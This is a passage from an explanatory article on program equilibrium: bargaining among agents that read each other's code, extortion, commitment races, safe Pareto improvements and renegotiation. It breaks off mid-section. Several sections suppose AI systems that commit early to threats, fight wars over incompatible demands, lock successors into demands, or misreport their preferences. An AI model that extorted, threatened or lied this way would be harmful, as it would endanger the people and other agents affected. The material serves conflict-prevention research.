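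Under Armstrong's rule, a player neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. If player 1 claims that the utilitarian solution is fair, player 2's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2, while player 1 still gets 3.33. One reader objected that a slightly spiteful player would make this claim even with nothing to gain, and that player 1 could also use it as a threat. Yudkowsky's version therefore includes a small penalty. A player might accept outcomes in a sequence such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so that the opponent always loses something by moving further from that player's idea of fairness. Other readers replied that two players who trust each other's code would want to make this penalty as small as possible.

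*Cooperative Oracles*, a post that formalises the idea, shows how much players can lose through a modest disagreement about what is fair. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and its opponent 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it accepts only outcomes that give its opponent at most 0.8 minus a tenth of its own shortfall. The best outcome that both accept is for each to cooperate about 77% of the time, which gives each about 0.77, or 0.23 less than mutual cooperation would.

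None of this determines what is fair. A responder could use the same kind of rule to support any demand, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the $5 split, or his equilibrium, from basic principles of decision theory. He argues that once people share an idea of fairness, the rule makes it stable, because no one gains by claiming more than others consider fair.

### Lying about payoffs

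Bargaining solutions depend on the players' utilities, and reading a program does not reveal what its owner wants. A program may correctly calculate the Nash solution from a table of payoffs that its owner made up. In a laboratory game with cash prizes, the amounts are public, but a player may care about more than money. In most other situations, the opponent has nothing to check the table against. An agent that can rewrite itself could even make a false table true by adopting the preferences it lists before negotiating.

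A player can gain by lying. Suppose deal B is worth the same to player 1 as no deal, but player 1 claims it is 3 units worse. If player 2 is honest, the Nash solution picks deal A for certain, and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less sensitive, but the same lie still raises player 1's payoff from 3.75 to 4.67, and a large enough lie can bring it as close to 6 as player 1 likes.

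Armstrong proves the general result in *Lying in negotiations*. Under either solution, a liar who knows an honest opponent's true utilities can choose any outcome that both prefer to disagreement. The liar only has to understate the value of every other outcome until none seems acceptable. If both players lie, they may fail to reach a deal. For example, if player 1 claims that deal B is 6 units worse than no deal and player 2 claims that deal A is 10 units worse, no lottery between A and B appears to benefit both players.

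A player can shift the egalitarian solution in their favour without lying about their preferences. If player 1 reports every payoff at half its size, the solution equalises the reported payoffs at 2.5 each, so player 1 actually gets 5 units, as in the Nash solution. The halved payoffs still describe player 1's preferences correctly, because the units of utility are arbitrary.

Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, says that, under a few further assumptions, liars can in at least some situations exploit any bargaining system that always reaches an efficient outcome. This remains true if the system calculates the disagreement point from the reported utilities. Yudkowsky proposed his rule in response to an earlier proof of this kind by Armstrong, and deliberately gave up efficiency.

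The rule removes the gain from exaggerating what is fair, but it doesn't protect a player who believes a false report of the other's payoffs. Player 2 calculates the acceptance probability from player 1's utilities. If player 2 believes player 1's report of payoffs at half their true size, the Nash solution looks exactly egalitarian, and player 2 always accepts it. A player with no reliable information about the other's payoffs would have to accept unfavourable deals rarely enough to deter the greediest opponent they can imagine, and would therefore reject many honest offers.

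### Freaky Fairness and larger groups

Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that two FairBots cooperate, also tried early on to combine source code with fair division. One of his rules divides each player's payoff by the range of that player's payoffs across the efficient outcomes, and maximises the sum. In the example with two deals, player 1's payoff ranges from 0 to 6 and player 2's from 2 to 5, so the rule maximises *u*₁/6 + *u*₂/3. This sum is the same for every efficient outcome, so the rule doesn't pick one, and a tiny change in the payoffs could make it choose either deal outright. Slepnev abandoned this approach after a reader pointed out that it may give a player less than they could get without cooperating.

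His next proposal, Freaky Fairness, applies to any number of players but assumes that they can transfer payoffs to each other, like money. *Freaky unfairness*, a critical post, summarises the program as follows:

1. For every possible group of players, calculate the security value, which is the total that the group can guarantee itself whatever the others do.
2. Compare the other players' source code with this program. Exact copies are friends, and all the others are enemies.
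3. If there are no enemies, play the outcome with the highest total and share it according to the Shapley value. This gives each player the average amount that they add to a group, taken over every order in which the players could join.
4. If there are enemies, help to hold them to their security value as a group.

If payoffs were transferable, the two players in the example would make deal A, which has the highest total, and player 1 would transfer 2 units to player 2. Each would get 4, compared with 3.33 under the egalitarian solution. This assumes that a unit is worth the same to both players.

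Slepnev claimed that no group of players could gain by abandoning the program together. *Freaky unfairness* refutes this with a game in which three players each nominate someone, possibly themselves, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. No one can guarantee anything alone, but any two players can guarantee $300. The Shapley value gives each player $100. A single player who deviates gets nothing, because the other two share the prize, but two players who deviate together can take $150 each.

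No other way of dividing the money would help. Each of the three pairs would need $300 to be satisfied. That adds up to $900, which counts every player twice, so the players would need $450 between them. Economists say such a game has an empty core, meaning that whatever the division, some group could do better by breaking away. Slepnev accepted the correction, though Freaky Fairness is still a program equilibrium because no player can gain by deviating alone. The Nash and egalitarian solutions would also give each player $100 here, so they have the same weakness.

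Like CliqueBot, Freaky Fairness treats a copy with a renamed variable as an enemy. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of players, so with 20 players the program has to calculate more than a million security values.

Armstrong's compromise extends to larger groups without comparing program texts. Each player gets the smallest amount that any other player considers fair for that player. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises this by giving each player a set of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited, and choosing an efficient outcome from those in every player's set. To guarantee that such an outcome exists, the post requires, roughly, that each player always have some response to the others that avoids exploitation, and that this response vary smoothly with what the others do. If several of the shared outcomes are efficient, the choice among them is arbitrary.

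One player with unusual views can do more damage in a group. Suppose three players divide 9 units. Players 1 and 2 think everyone should get 3, but player 3 thinks the others should get 2 each and player 3 should get 5. Under Armstrong's rule, players 1 and 2 get 2 each and player 3 gets 3. The remaining 2 units are wasted, and the loss falls entirely on players 1 and 2, who agreed with each other.

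## Threats, extortion and the power to commit first

A bargaining solution starts from what the players get if they fail to agree. A player who can make that outcome worse for the other side may therefore get a better deal without doing any harm. Programs make this easier because a program can carry out a harmful action even when its owner would no longer want it to.

Programs can include harmful actions for different reasons. In Chicken, both drivers may submit a program that swerves if the other driver swerves and goes straight otherwise. The crash is then a punishment that holds the drivers to an outcome both would have agreed to. A driver who demands money for not crashing is making a threat to shift the outcome in their own favour. A driver can also submit a program that goes straight whatever it reads. This unconditional commitment leaves the other driver to choose between swerving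 and crashing.

### Going straight whatever happens

Suppose player 1 submits a program that always goes straight, and player 2 submits one that reads its opponent's code and makes the best reply. Player 2's program swerves, so player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so this is a program equilibrium. Swerving is player 2's best action against this opponent, since no other action would earn more than 1. But because player 2's program always makes the best reply, player 1 does best by submitting a program that always goes straight.

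The program that always goes straight gets 0 against a copy of itself and against a punisher, a program that swerves only if its opponent does. Suppose a fraction *y* of opponents yield and the rest punish. Always going straight then scores 4*y* on average, while the punisher scores 3 against either kind. Always going straight therefore does better only if more than three quarters of opponents yield.

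Punishing a program that always goes straight lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and can't change the program's behavior, because the program ignores its input. Punishment helps the punisher only if player 1 expects it and so submits a different program. Each player would therefore like to be known as a punisher before the other chooses a program.

A player who makes demands benefits from being easy to read. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a player who claims resources and another who sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. They sometimes end up in conflict even though each knows the other's preferences, and noisier observation makes conflict more likely. If both players make claims, each does better when the other observes their claims more precisely.

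### Commitment races

If the advantage goes to whoever commits first, both players will hurry to commit. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this can go wrong for consequentialists, agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions and not about how their situation arose. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whether an agent commits "first" depends on which commitments it has already learned about when it makes its own, not on clock time.

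In Chicken, the decision to commit early has the same payoffs as the game itself. If one driver commits to going straight and the other waits, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both commit, they crash. If both wait, they can submit punishers and get 3 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits early half the time and gets 2 on average, instead of the 3 they would get if both waited.

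This can happen even if neither player is aggressive. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences that each commit early to punishing bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, their commitments lead them into war. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a simpler case, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because verification takes time, each commits before it sees that the other has done the same.

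One objection is that capable agents would see the disaster coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that such agents have a reason to commit before they have thought enough. An agent that studies its opponent may discover a commitment that it then has to yield to, which it could have avoided by not looking. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that software can bind itself more easily and credibly than people can, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He thinks the problem could be serious but is not certain that it is.

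*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), originally argued that an agent can escape pressure by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. This removes the other agent's leverage, but if both agents do it, each commits without knowing what the other will demand, and their demands may clash. In a later note at the top of the post, the author reports a potentially fatal flaw and makes a more modest claim, that the proposal can stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster. Armstrong's rule, which gives each player what the other considers fair for them, would have this effect in DiGiovanni's example. Each system would get 40%, and they would waste 20% of the resource instead of fighting over all of it.

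A mandatory waiting period before commitments become binding might also help. During this period, each player could see the others' commitments and withdraw their own. But the players might then race to exploit the end of the period instead.

The most promising reply is that a player can commit, before meeting the opponent, to a program that plays its part in a fair outcome with anyone who does the same. This is much safer than committing to go straight, because two players who both do it get 3 each. The problem remains when players disagree about what is fair, as Kokotajlo's two agents did even though both had made conditional commitments.

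### An extortionate program

A program can also exploit its opponent while rewarding cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma where giving 3 units costs 1, consider this variant of the ε-grounded bot:

```
with probability ε:
    return Cooperate
if opponent(this program) cooperates:
    return Cooperate with probability 1/2, otherwise Defect
return Defect
```

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q* and ε is close to 0. The extorter then cooperates with probability *q*/2. The opponent's expected payoff is

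1 − *q* + 3*q*/2 = 1 + *q*/2,

and the extorter's is

1 − *q*/2 + 3*q* = 1 + 5*q*/2.

An unconditional cooperator gains 0.5 over mutual defection and ends with 1.5, while the extorter gains 2.5 and ends with 3.5. The extorter's opponent still does better by cooperating than by defecting, which would leave it with about 1. This holds for any ε below 1/3.

Whatever *q* is, the extorter gains five times as much as its opponent. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies with this property in the repeated game. These strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, let one player enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores, however the other plays. Such a strategy needs to remember only the previous round, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. *The evolutionary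 extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* measures the exploitation with a number called the extortion factor. This factor is 5 for the program above and 1 for tit for tat.

Press and Dyson also found that a player can fix the opponent's score, and a program can do the same. If the program cooperates with probability 2/3 when the simulated opponent cooperates and 1/3 when the simulated opponent defects, and ε is again close to 0, the opponent gets 2 whatever it does.

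Against a player who simply adjusts towards a higher score, extortion works, because the best reply is to give in. It works less well against programs that respond in kind:

| Opponent, with ε = 0.01 for every bot | Extorter's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.50 | 1.52 |
| ε-grounded bot | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Another extorter | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Always defects | 0.99 | 1.03 |

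Two extorters cooperate only about 2% of the time, because each halves the other's already low rate of cooperation. The result is almost the same when an extorter meets an ε-grounded bot, because the extorter halves the bot's rate of cooperation and the bot copies the extorter. The extorter's owner would have got 3 by submitting another ε-grounded bot instead.

Evidence from the repeated game fits this pattern. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and the people knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that extortionate strategies are unstable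 in evolving populations, where extorters also meet each other.

The folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which the extorter gets 3.5 and the victim gets 1.5. But the victim's program can't cooperate unconditionally, because the extorter's owner would then switch to a program that always defects. It has to cooperate when the extorter cooperates at least half the time, and punish anything less.

### Threats and the disagreement point

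An extorter in the prisoner's dilemma can only withhold a benefit, but in other games a player can inflict harm, which changes what happens if there is no deal. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, cite John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's distinction between bargaining with fixed threats and bargaining with variable threats. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what each player gets without an agreement. They are variable if the players can choose how to retaliate and commit to it, as they can when their programs read each other.

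Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining solution to such situations. Each player first chooses a threat, which may be a mixed strategy. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash bargaining solution then picks the outcome. Each player chooses the threat that leads to the best final deal for itself, knowing that the other is doing the same.

A variant of Kalai and Kalai's Sacrifice game shows the effect. In the original game, player 1 can do nothing, which leaves both players with 0, or sacrifice 1 unit so that player 2 gets 3. Player 2 has no action, but the players can pay each other. The variant adds a third option for player 1, which lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and player 2's by 5.

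If player 1 threatens to decline, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The best available total is 2, and with money payments the Nash solution divides the gain equally, so each player gets 1. If player 1 threatens to do harm, the disagreement point is (−1, −5). The gain from agreeing is then 8, and an equal split gives payoffs of 3 and −1. Player 1 makes the sacrifice and player 2 pays 4 for it. The harm is never carried out, but player 2 ends up worse off than if player 1 had not been there.

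The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, gives the same result by a different route. Kalai and Kalai split any two-player game with money payments into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get half the total of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If *A* is player 1's table of payoffs and *B* is player 2's, player 1's coco value is

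max (*A* + *B*)/2 + minmax (*A* − *B*)/2,

where "minmax" is the value of the competitive part to player 1 when both play it as well as they can. Player 2 gets the same first term minus the second.

| Player 1's action | Payoffs | Half the total | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sacrifice | −1, 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Harm | −1, −5 | −3 | 2 |

The highest half-total is 1 and the highest half-difference is 2, so player 1 gets 1 + 2 = 3 and player 2 gets 1 − 2 = −1. Each further unit of harm that player 1 could do to player 2 would move another half unit from player 2 to player 1. If player 1 could destroy 100 units with the same loss to itself, the coco value would be (50.5, −48.5).

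*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. One is that a player who gains an extra strategy must not end up with less. Kalai and Kalai argue that an arbitrator should not penalise players for revealing more options, which is reasonable if the options are useful, but the axiom also covers options for harming the other player. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman) defines a value for any number of players that also reflects their ability to threaten each other, and that equals the coco value when there are two players.

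Kalai and Kalai recommend their value as a focal point because folk theorems, including Tennenholtz's, leave so many equilibria. The option of doing harm adds more by lowering player 2's minimax value from 0 to −5, so that even very bad outcomes for player 2 become equilibria. The folk theorem still allows an equilibrium in which player 2 pays only 1, just enough to cover the sacrifice.

### The ROSE value

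Diffractor, a forum writer, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that the coco value comes from a contest in which each player maximises their own utility minus the other's, so players will accept a loss if it hurts the opponent more. Diffractor's alternative is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", in which each player maximises only their own utility.

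One player, chosen at random, has the initiative and commits to a strategy. The other would normally make the reply that is best for themselves, so the first player pays them just enough to make the reply with the highest total instead. The most that player 1 can obtain in this way is

*S*₁ = max over *x* of [ max over *y* of (*u*₁ + *u*₂) − max over *y* of *u*₂ ],

where *x* is player 1's strategy and *y* is player 2's. Player 2 then offers to guarantee player 1 this amount in exchange for the best joint outcome, and keeps the rest. If *M* is the highest possible total, player 1's average over the two orders is (*M* + *S*₁ − *S*₂)/2.

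In Chicken with money payments, a driver who has the initiative can commit to going straight and get 4. The drivers get 6 in total if both swerve, so the other driver pays 1 to get the first driver to swerve too, and ends with 2. Committing first is still an advantage, but each driver is equally likely to have it, so each gets 3 on average.

In the Sacrifice game, player 1 would decline if left alone and get 0. The ROSE value therefore gives player 1 only 0 and player 2 the whole gain of 2. The following table compares the solutions, including a case where doing harm earns player 1 a small profit instead of costing anything. The first row divides the gain equally, starting from whatever player 1 would do out of self-interest:

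| | No harmful option | Harm costs player 1 one unit | Harm earns player 1 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division from self-interest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3.505, −1.505 |
| Nash's variable threats and coco | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 3.505, −1.505 |
| ROSE | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.01, 1.99 |

Equal division from self-interest ignores player 1's threat when the harm would lower player 1's own payoff, because player 1 then has no reason to do it. If the harm becomes even slightly profitable, player 1's payoff jumps by about 2.5, so player 1 would gain by acquiring a taste for harm or pretending to have one. Under the ROSE value, player 1 receives only the 0.01 that the harm was worth.

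For games where one player acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is the only efficient solution that meets four other conditions. Each player gets at least what they can secure alone, duplicate actions make no difference, extra actions never hurt the player who acts, and the power to destroy payoffs at will has no effect. There is no equally convincing proof for games where both players act. In those games, a new option can leave a player worse off under the ROSE value, which therefore violates the axiom that lets threats affect the coco value.

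This protection also means that player 1 in the Sacrifice game gets nothing for creating a gain of 2. Similarly, a supplier who had already bought materials would recover only the remaining cost of handing over the goods, so suppliers would have to negotiate before buying anything.

The ROSE value also resists only harm that does not depend on what the victim does. Suppose player 2 owns an object worth 10 to player 2 and 4 to player 1, and can keep it or hand it over. Player 2 keeps it, so the ROSE value is (0, 10). Now suppose player 1 can set a trap that costs nothing and leaves player 2 with −100 if player 2 keeps the object. With the initiative, player 1 can set the trap and receive the object, so *S*₁ rises from 0 to 4. The ROSE value becomes (2, 8), and the coco value changes from (0, 10) to (7, 3). A worse trap would not raise player 1's ROSE value further, because that value depends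 on what player 1 can take, not on how much player 2 would suffer. Without money payments, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the players then have to choose among them.

### Refusing to give in

Player 2 could instead submit a program that never pays in response to threats. The program would need to recognise threats, which is difficult because in both a threat and an ordinary offer, player 1 does one thing if paid and another if not. For example, one program for player 1 makes the sacrifice if player 2 pays 2, and otherwise declines. Another makes the sacrifice if player 2 pays 4, and otherwise does harm. To call only the second a threat, player 2 needs a baseline for what player 1 would have done anyway.

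A natural baseline is what player 1 would do out of self-interest if player 2 had no way to respond. Player 1 would then decline to harm or sacrifice, so harm is a threat and a sacrifice in exchange for payment is an offer. But if the harm is profitable, as when a factory pollutes a river because this is cheaper, it is part of the baseline and a payment to stop is compensation. Player 2's program can't detect this difference from the code. It can run player 1's program against an opponent that never pays. If player 1's program declines, its threat was aimed only at those who pay. If it does harm, its owner may be a committed threatener or an ordinary polluter, and distinguishing them requires knowing the owner's true payoffs.

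In Chicken, self-interest doesn't provide a baseline for identifying threats, because each driver's best action depends on what the other does. A driver who always goes straight can call the punisher's crash a threat, since the punisher would do better to swerve. The punisher can say the same about the other driver's going straight. If each refuses to give in to the other, they crash. They can't settle who is threatening whom without first agreeing that mutual swerving is the fair outcome.

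The prisoner's dilemma has the opposite problem. Each player would defect out of self-interest anyway, so the extorter is offering a bad trade rather than making a threat. A policy of refusing threats therefore doesn't protect the victim, who needs a standard of fairness. The probabilistic rule that Yudkowsky proposed for unfair offers works here. If the victim cooperates slightly less than 80% of the time, the extorter gets just under the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the victim gets almost 1.4 instead of 1.5.

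Refusal deters only threateners who take it into account. Suppose every potential threatener in the Sacrifice game demands 4 from players who pay, leaving them with −1. If player 2's program refuses, opportunists read this in its code and accept the equal division, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1. But a fraction *u* of threateners have committed themselves in advance and do harm regardless. Refusing then gives player 2

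(1 − *u*) − 5*u* = 1 − 6*u*,

which is better than paying only if *u* is below 1/3.

Player 2 does not have to refuse every time. A threatener gets 3 if player 2 pays and −1 if it must carry out the harm, compared with 1 from the equal division, so threatening is unprofitable as long as player 2 pays less than half the time and the threatener can't predict when. Paying almost half the time gives player 2 about 1 − 4*u*. If *u* is below 1/2, this is better than always paying.

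Whether player 2 should refuse depends more on the harm risked than on the amount demanded. If player 1 could destroy 100 units and still demanded only 4, always refusing would be worthwhile only if fewer than 2% of threateners were committed in advance, and refusing about half the time only if fewer than 4% were. Threateners may be committed because they expected most people to give in, or because they use a different baseline and believe that they are the ones resisting a threat. Against committed threateners, player 2 gains more by reducing the damage than by refusing, for example with a surrogate goal, which diverts threats towards something that player 2 does not mind losing.

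## Repairing failed bargains without agreeing on what is fair

Players who cannot prevent incompatible demands can still try to make the resulting failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to all players' strategies that leaves each player at least as well off, whatever the original strategies were. Players can therefore benefit from one without agreeing on who should get what or how likely a conflict is. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who have representatives play for them.

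### Two countries and a desert

In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country either raises an army or does not, and either demands the desert or yields it:

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
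| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army strictly dominates not raising one, so if the two parliaments tell their representatives to do the best they can, both countries will arm. They will go to war if both demand the desert. The parliaments don't know what their representatives will do and cannot assign probabilities to it.

They can instead tell the representatives not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war:

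| | Demand | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The representatives now face the same payoffs as in the armed part of the original game, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. With other probabilities the gain may be larger or smaller, but the new instructions never make either country worse off.

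Write Γ for the original game, Γˢ for the modified one, and Π for the outcome that the representatives reach in a game. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every player *i*.

The argument for the desert game assumes that representatives ignore strictly dominated actions and play games with the same structure in the same way. Representatives who can make further commitments of their own might not ignore dominated actions. Representatives guided by focal points might play two such games differently because the actions have different names.

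A country that disarmed alone would get −5, so each country's instructions have to depend on the other's. Each parliament can submit a program that plays the modified game if the other program is analogous, and otherwise raises an army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided the original way of playing gives each player at least their minimax value.

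Sometimes only one player has to change their instructions. In another of their examples, two robots each choose between two projects. Robot 1 is tempted to steal a shared resource, so robot 2 guards it, which wastes effort. Player 1 can forbid robot 1 to steal and rewrite its payoffs so that its choice of project looks the same as before. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and every combination of projects becomes better for both players:

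| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Payoffs with theft and guarding | Payoffs without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Such improvements can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, under their two assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete. The problem can be solved efficiently if the players can invent new actions for their representatives and assign any feasible payoffs to the resulting outcomes.

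### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something it would otherwise not mind losing, so that threateners target that instead. In the earlier variant of the Sacrifice game, player 1 can give up 1 unit to do 5 units of harm to player 2. If player 2 always refuses the demand, and a fraction *u* of threateners carry out their threats anyway, player 2's expected payoff is 1 − 6*u*. Suppose player 2's program treats the destruction of a worthless token as a loss of 5 units, and player 1 can destroy the token by giving up 0.9 units. If the program responds the same way to both threats, player 1 does better to threaten the token. Once all threateners do so, player 2's expected payoff is 1 − *u*. With *u* at 0.2, it rises from −0.2 to 0.8, and a threatener who carries out the threat loses 0.9 instead of 1.

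This works only if player 2 gives in to threats against the token as often as to threats of real harm. If player 2 gave in less often, threateners would go back to threatening real harm. DiGiovanni calls a policy of giving in equally often "concession-equivalent" in a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. If threateners can't be sure that player 2 follows such a policy, a token that is easier to destroy can compensate them for the risk.

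In simulated conflict, the players bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result. Suppose a territory is worth 100, each side would win it half the time, and fighting would do 40 worth of damage to each side. A real war is then worth 10 to each side on average, and a simulated one 50. DiGiovanni suggests single combat as a possible historical precedent. Although failing to agree is now less harmful, the players must still bargain as if it led to a real war.

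An SPI improves on the original strategies, but a player may have a third option that is better than both. DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld with pointing out this gap in the argument for SPIs. One response is to look for changes that improve on every program the players might have submitted, rather than on one default way of playing.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such a change from renegotiation functions. A renegotiation function assigns to each outcome another outcome that is at least as good for every player, and strictly better for someone in at least one case. Each player takes the program they would otherwise have submitted, calls it the default, and puts it inside a new program:

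```
if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
    a = the outcome of the two defaults
    if both renegotiation functions turn a into the same outcome:
        return this player's part of that outcome
    otherwise:
        return this player's part of a
otherwise:
    return default(other program)
```

The first line checks that the other program has the same structure, though its default and renegotiation function may differ. The second line works out *a*, the outcome if the defaults read each other. In the Scheduling Game, where two people miss each other unless they choose the same time slot, the defaults might be "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", so *a* is a missed meeting. If both renegotiation functions turn a missed meeting into a meeting at Slot 3, both programs choose Slot 3, and each player gets 1 instead of 0. If the functions disagree, the players still miss each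 other. If the other program has a different structure, the default plays as usual.

If both players use the same function, the change is an SPI. When the defaults would have produced some outcome *a*, the new programs produce the outcome that the function assigns to *a*. By definition, this outcome is at least as good for both players as *a*, whatever the defaults were.

This does not yet show that each player wants to submit a renegotiation program. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. Roughly, if two programs don't renegotiate with each other, each must respond to the other exactly as it would to the other's default. Suppose player 1 puts a program inside a renegotiation program. There are three cases:

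- Player 2's program does not renegotiate. Player 1's default then plays as usual, and by assumption player 2's program responds as it would have done anyway.
- Player 2's program renegotiates, but the two functions disagree. The defaults then determine the outcome.
- Player 2's program renegotiates and the functions agree. The outcome is then at least as good for player 1 as before.

Player 1 therefore never loses by making the change, whatever renegotiation function they use. If players also prefer to renegotiate whenever it gives them the same expected payoff as not renegotiating, they will all submit renegotiation programs.

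The assumption is plausible for programs that respond to behaviour, because a renegotiation program treats non-renegotiators as its default would. But it fails for some programs that compare texts, including one in the Scheduling Game. The yielding program yields only to the exact text "always Slot 1". If player 1 puts that text inside a renegotiation program, the texts no longer match, so the yielding program chooses Slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. To satisfy the assumption, the yielding program would have to yield to any renegotiation program whose default is "always Slot 1".

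### Choosing among improvements

Players who all want to renegotiate may still insist on different improvements. One player's function may turn missed meetings into meetings at Slot 3, while the other's turns them into a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2. Both outcomes are better than a missed meeting, but the players still miss each other because their functions differ. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives an example with simulated war, where one side may accept only a lottery that reflects each side's chance of winning, while the other insists on equal chances.

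DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one:

```
if the other program is also of this kind:
    a = the outcome of the two defaults
    S = the outcomes that are in both players' sets
    if S is not empty:
        a = the outcome that a shared selection rule picks from S
    return this player's part of a
otherwise:
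    return default(other program)
```

Each set may depend on how the other program chooses its own set. The selection rule must pick an outcome that is efficient among those in *S*. The players need to use the same rule, but have no reason to argue over which one, because they can reach the same outcomes under any such rule by changing their sets, for example by announcing only the outcome they want to reach.

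The theorem says that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, the players will renegotiate at least to the Pareto meet minimum. This is a list of payoffs, one for each player, in which player *i* gets

min over efficient outcomes *a* of *u*ᵢ(*a*).

The Pareto meet minimum gives each player as much as they get in their least favourite efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes range from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). In the earlier bargaining example with two deals, the efficient outcomes range from (6, 2) to (0, 5), so it is (0, 2).

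Suppose two stubborn programs in the Scheduling Game have failed to agree, leaving both players with 0. Player 1 can expand its set of acceptable outcomes to include those from (1, 1) to (3, 1). None of these gives player 2 more than the 1 it could have got by accepting Slot 1. Player 2 can likewise add the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Only (1, 1) is in both sets, so the players get 1 each. In the bargaining example, player 1 adds the outcomes from (0, 2) to (6, 2), player 2 adds those from (0, 2) to (0, 5), and they end up at (0, 2).

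DiGiovanni and colleagues call the outcomes that a player adds that player's Pareto meet projection. If the programs would otherwise produce payoffs (*u*₁, *u*₂), and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the payoffs in the Pareto meet minimum, player 1 adds every outcome in which player 1 gets at least max(*m*₁, *u*₁) and player 2 gets exactly max(*m*₂, *u*₂). The added outcomes have to depend on what would happen without them. For example, if the players would otherwise agree on (1.5, 0.5) but player 1 always added (1, 1), the selection rule might pick (1, 1) instead, and player 1 would lose half a unit. Player 1's projection of (1.5, 0.5) contains only outcomes that give player 1 at least 1.5.

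The proof shows that a player never loses by adding these outcomes, provided that the other player does not respond by becoming less accommodating:

1. If none of the added outcomes is in the other player's set, nothing changes.
2. If some are, and the players would otherwise have failed to agree, they now agree on one of the added outcomes. It is at least as good for both as failure.
3. If some are, and the players would have agreed anyway, every added outcome in *S* is at least as good for both as the old agreement. The theorem assumes that adding such outcomes never makes the selection rule pick one that is worse for somebody.

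If players make these additions whenever doing so doesn't make them worse off, everyone will make them. The sets then overlap at an outcome that gives each player at least their payoff in the Pareto meet minimum. This guarantee is similar to Rabin's for players who talk before a game, but it also covers players with mistaken beliefs about each other's programs, as long as those beliefs satisfy the assumptions.

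### A weak guarantee

The guarantee is much weaker in some games than in others:

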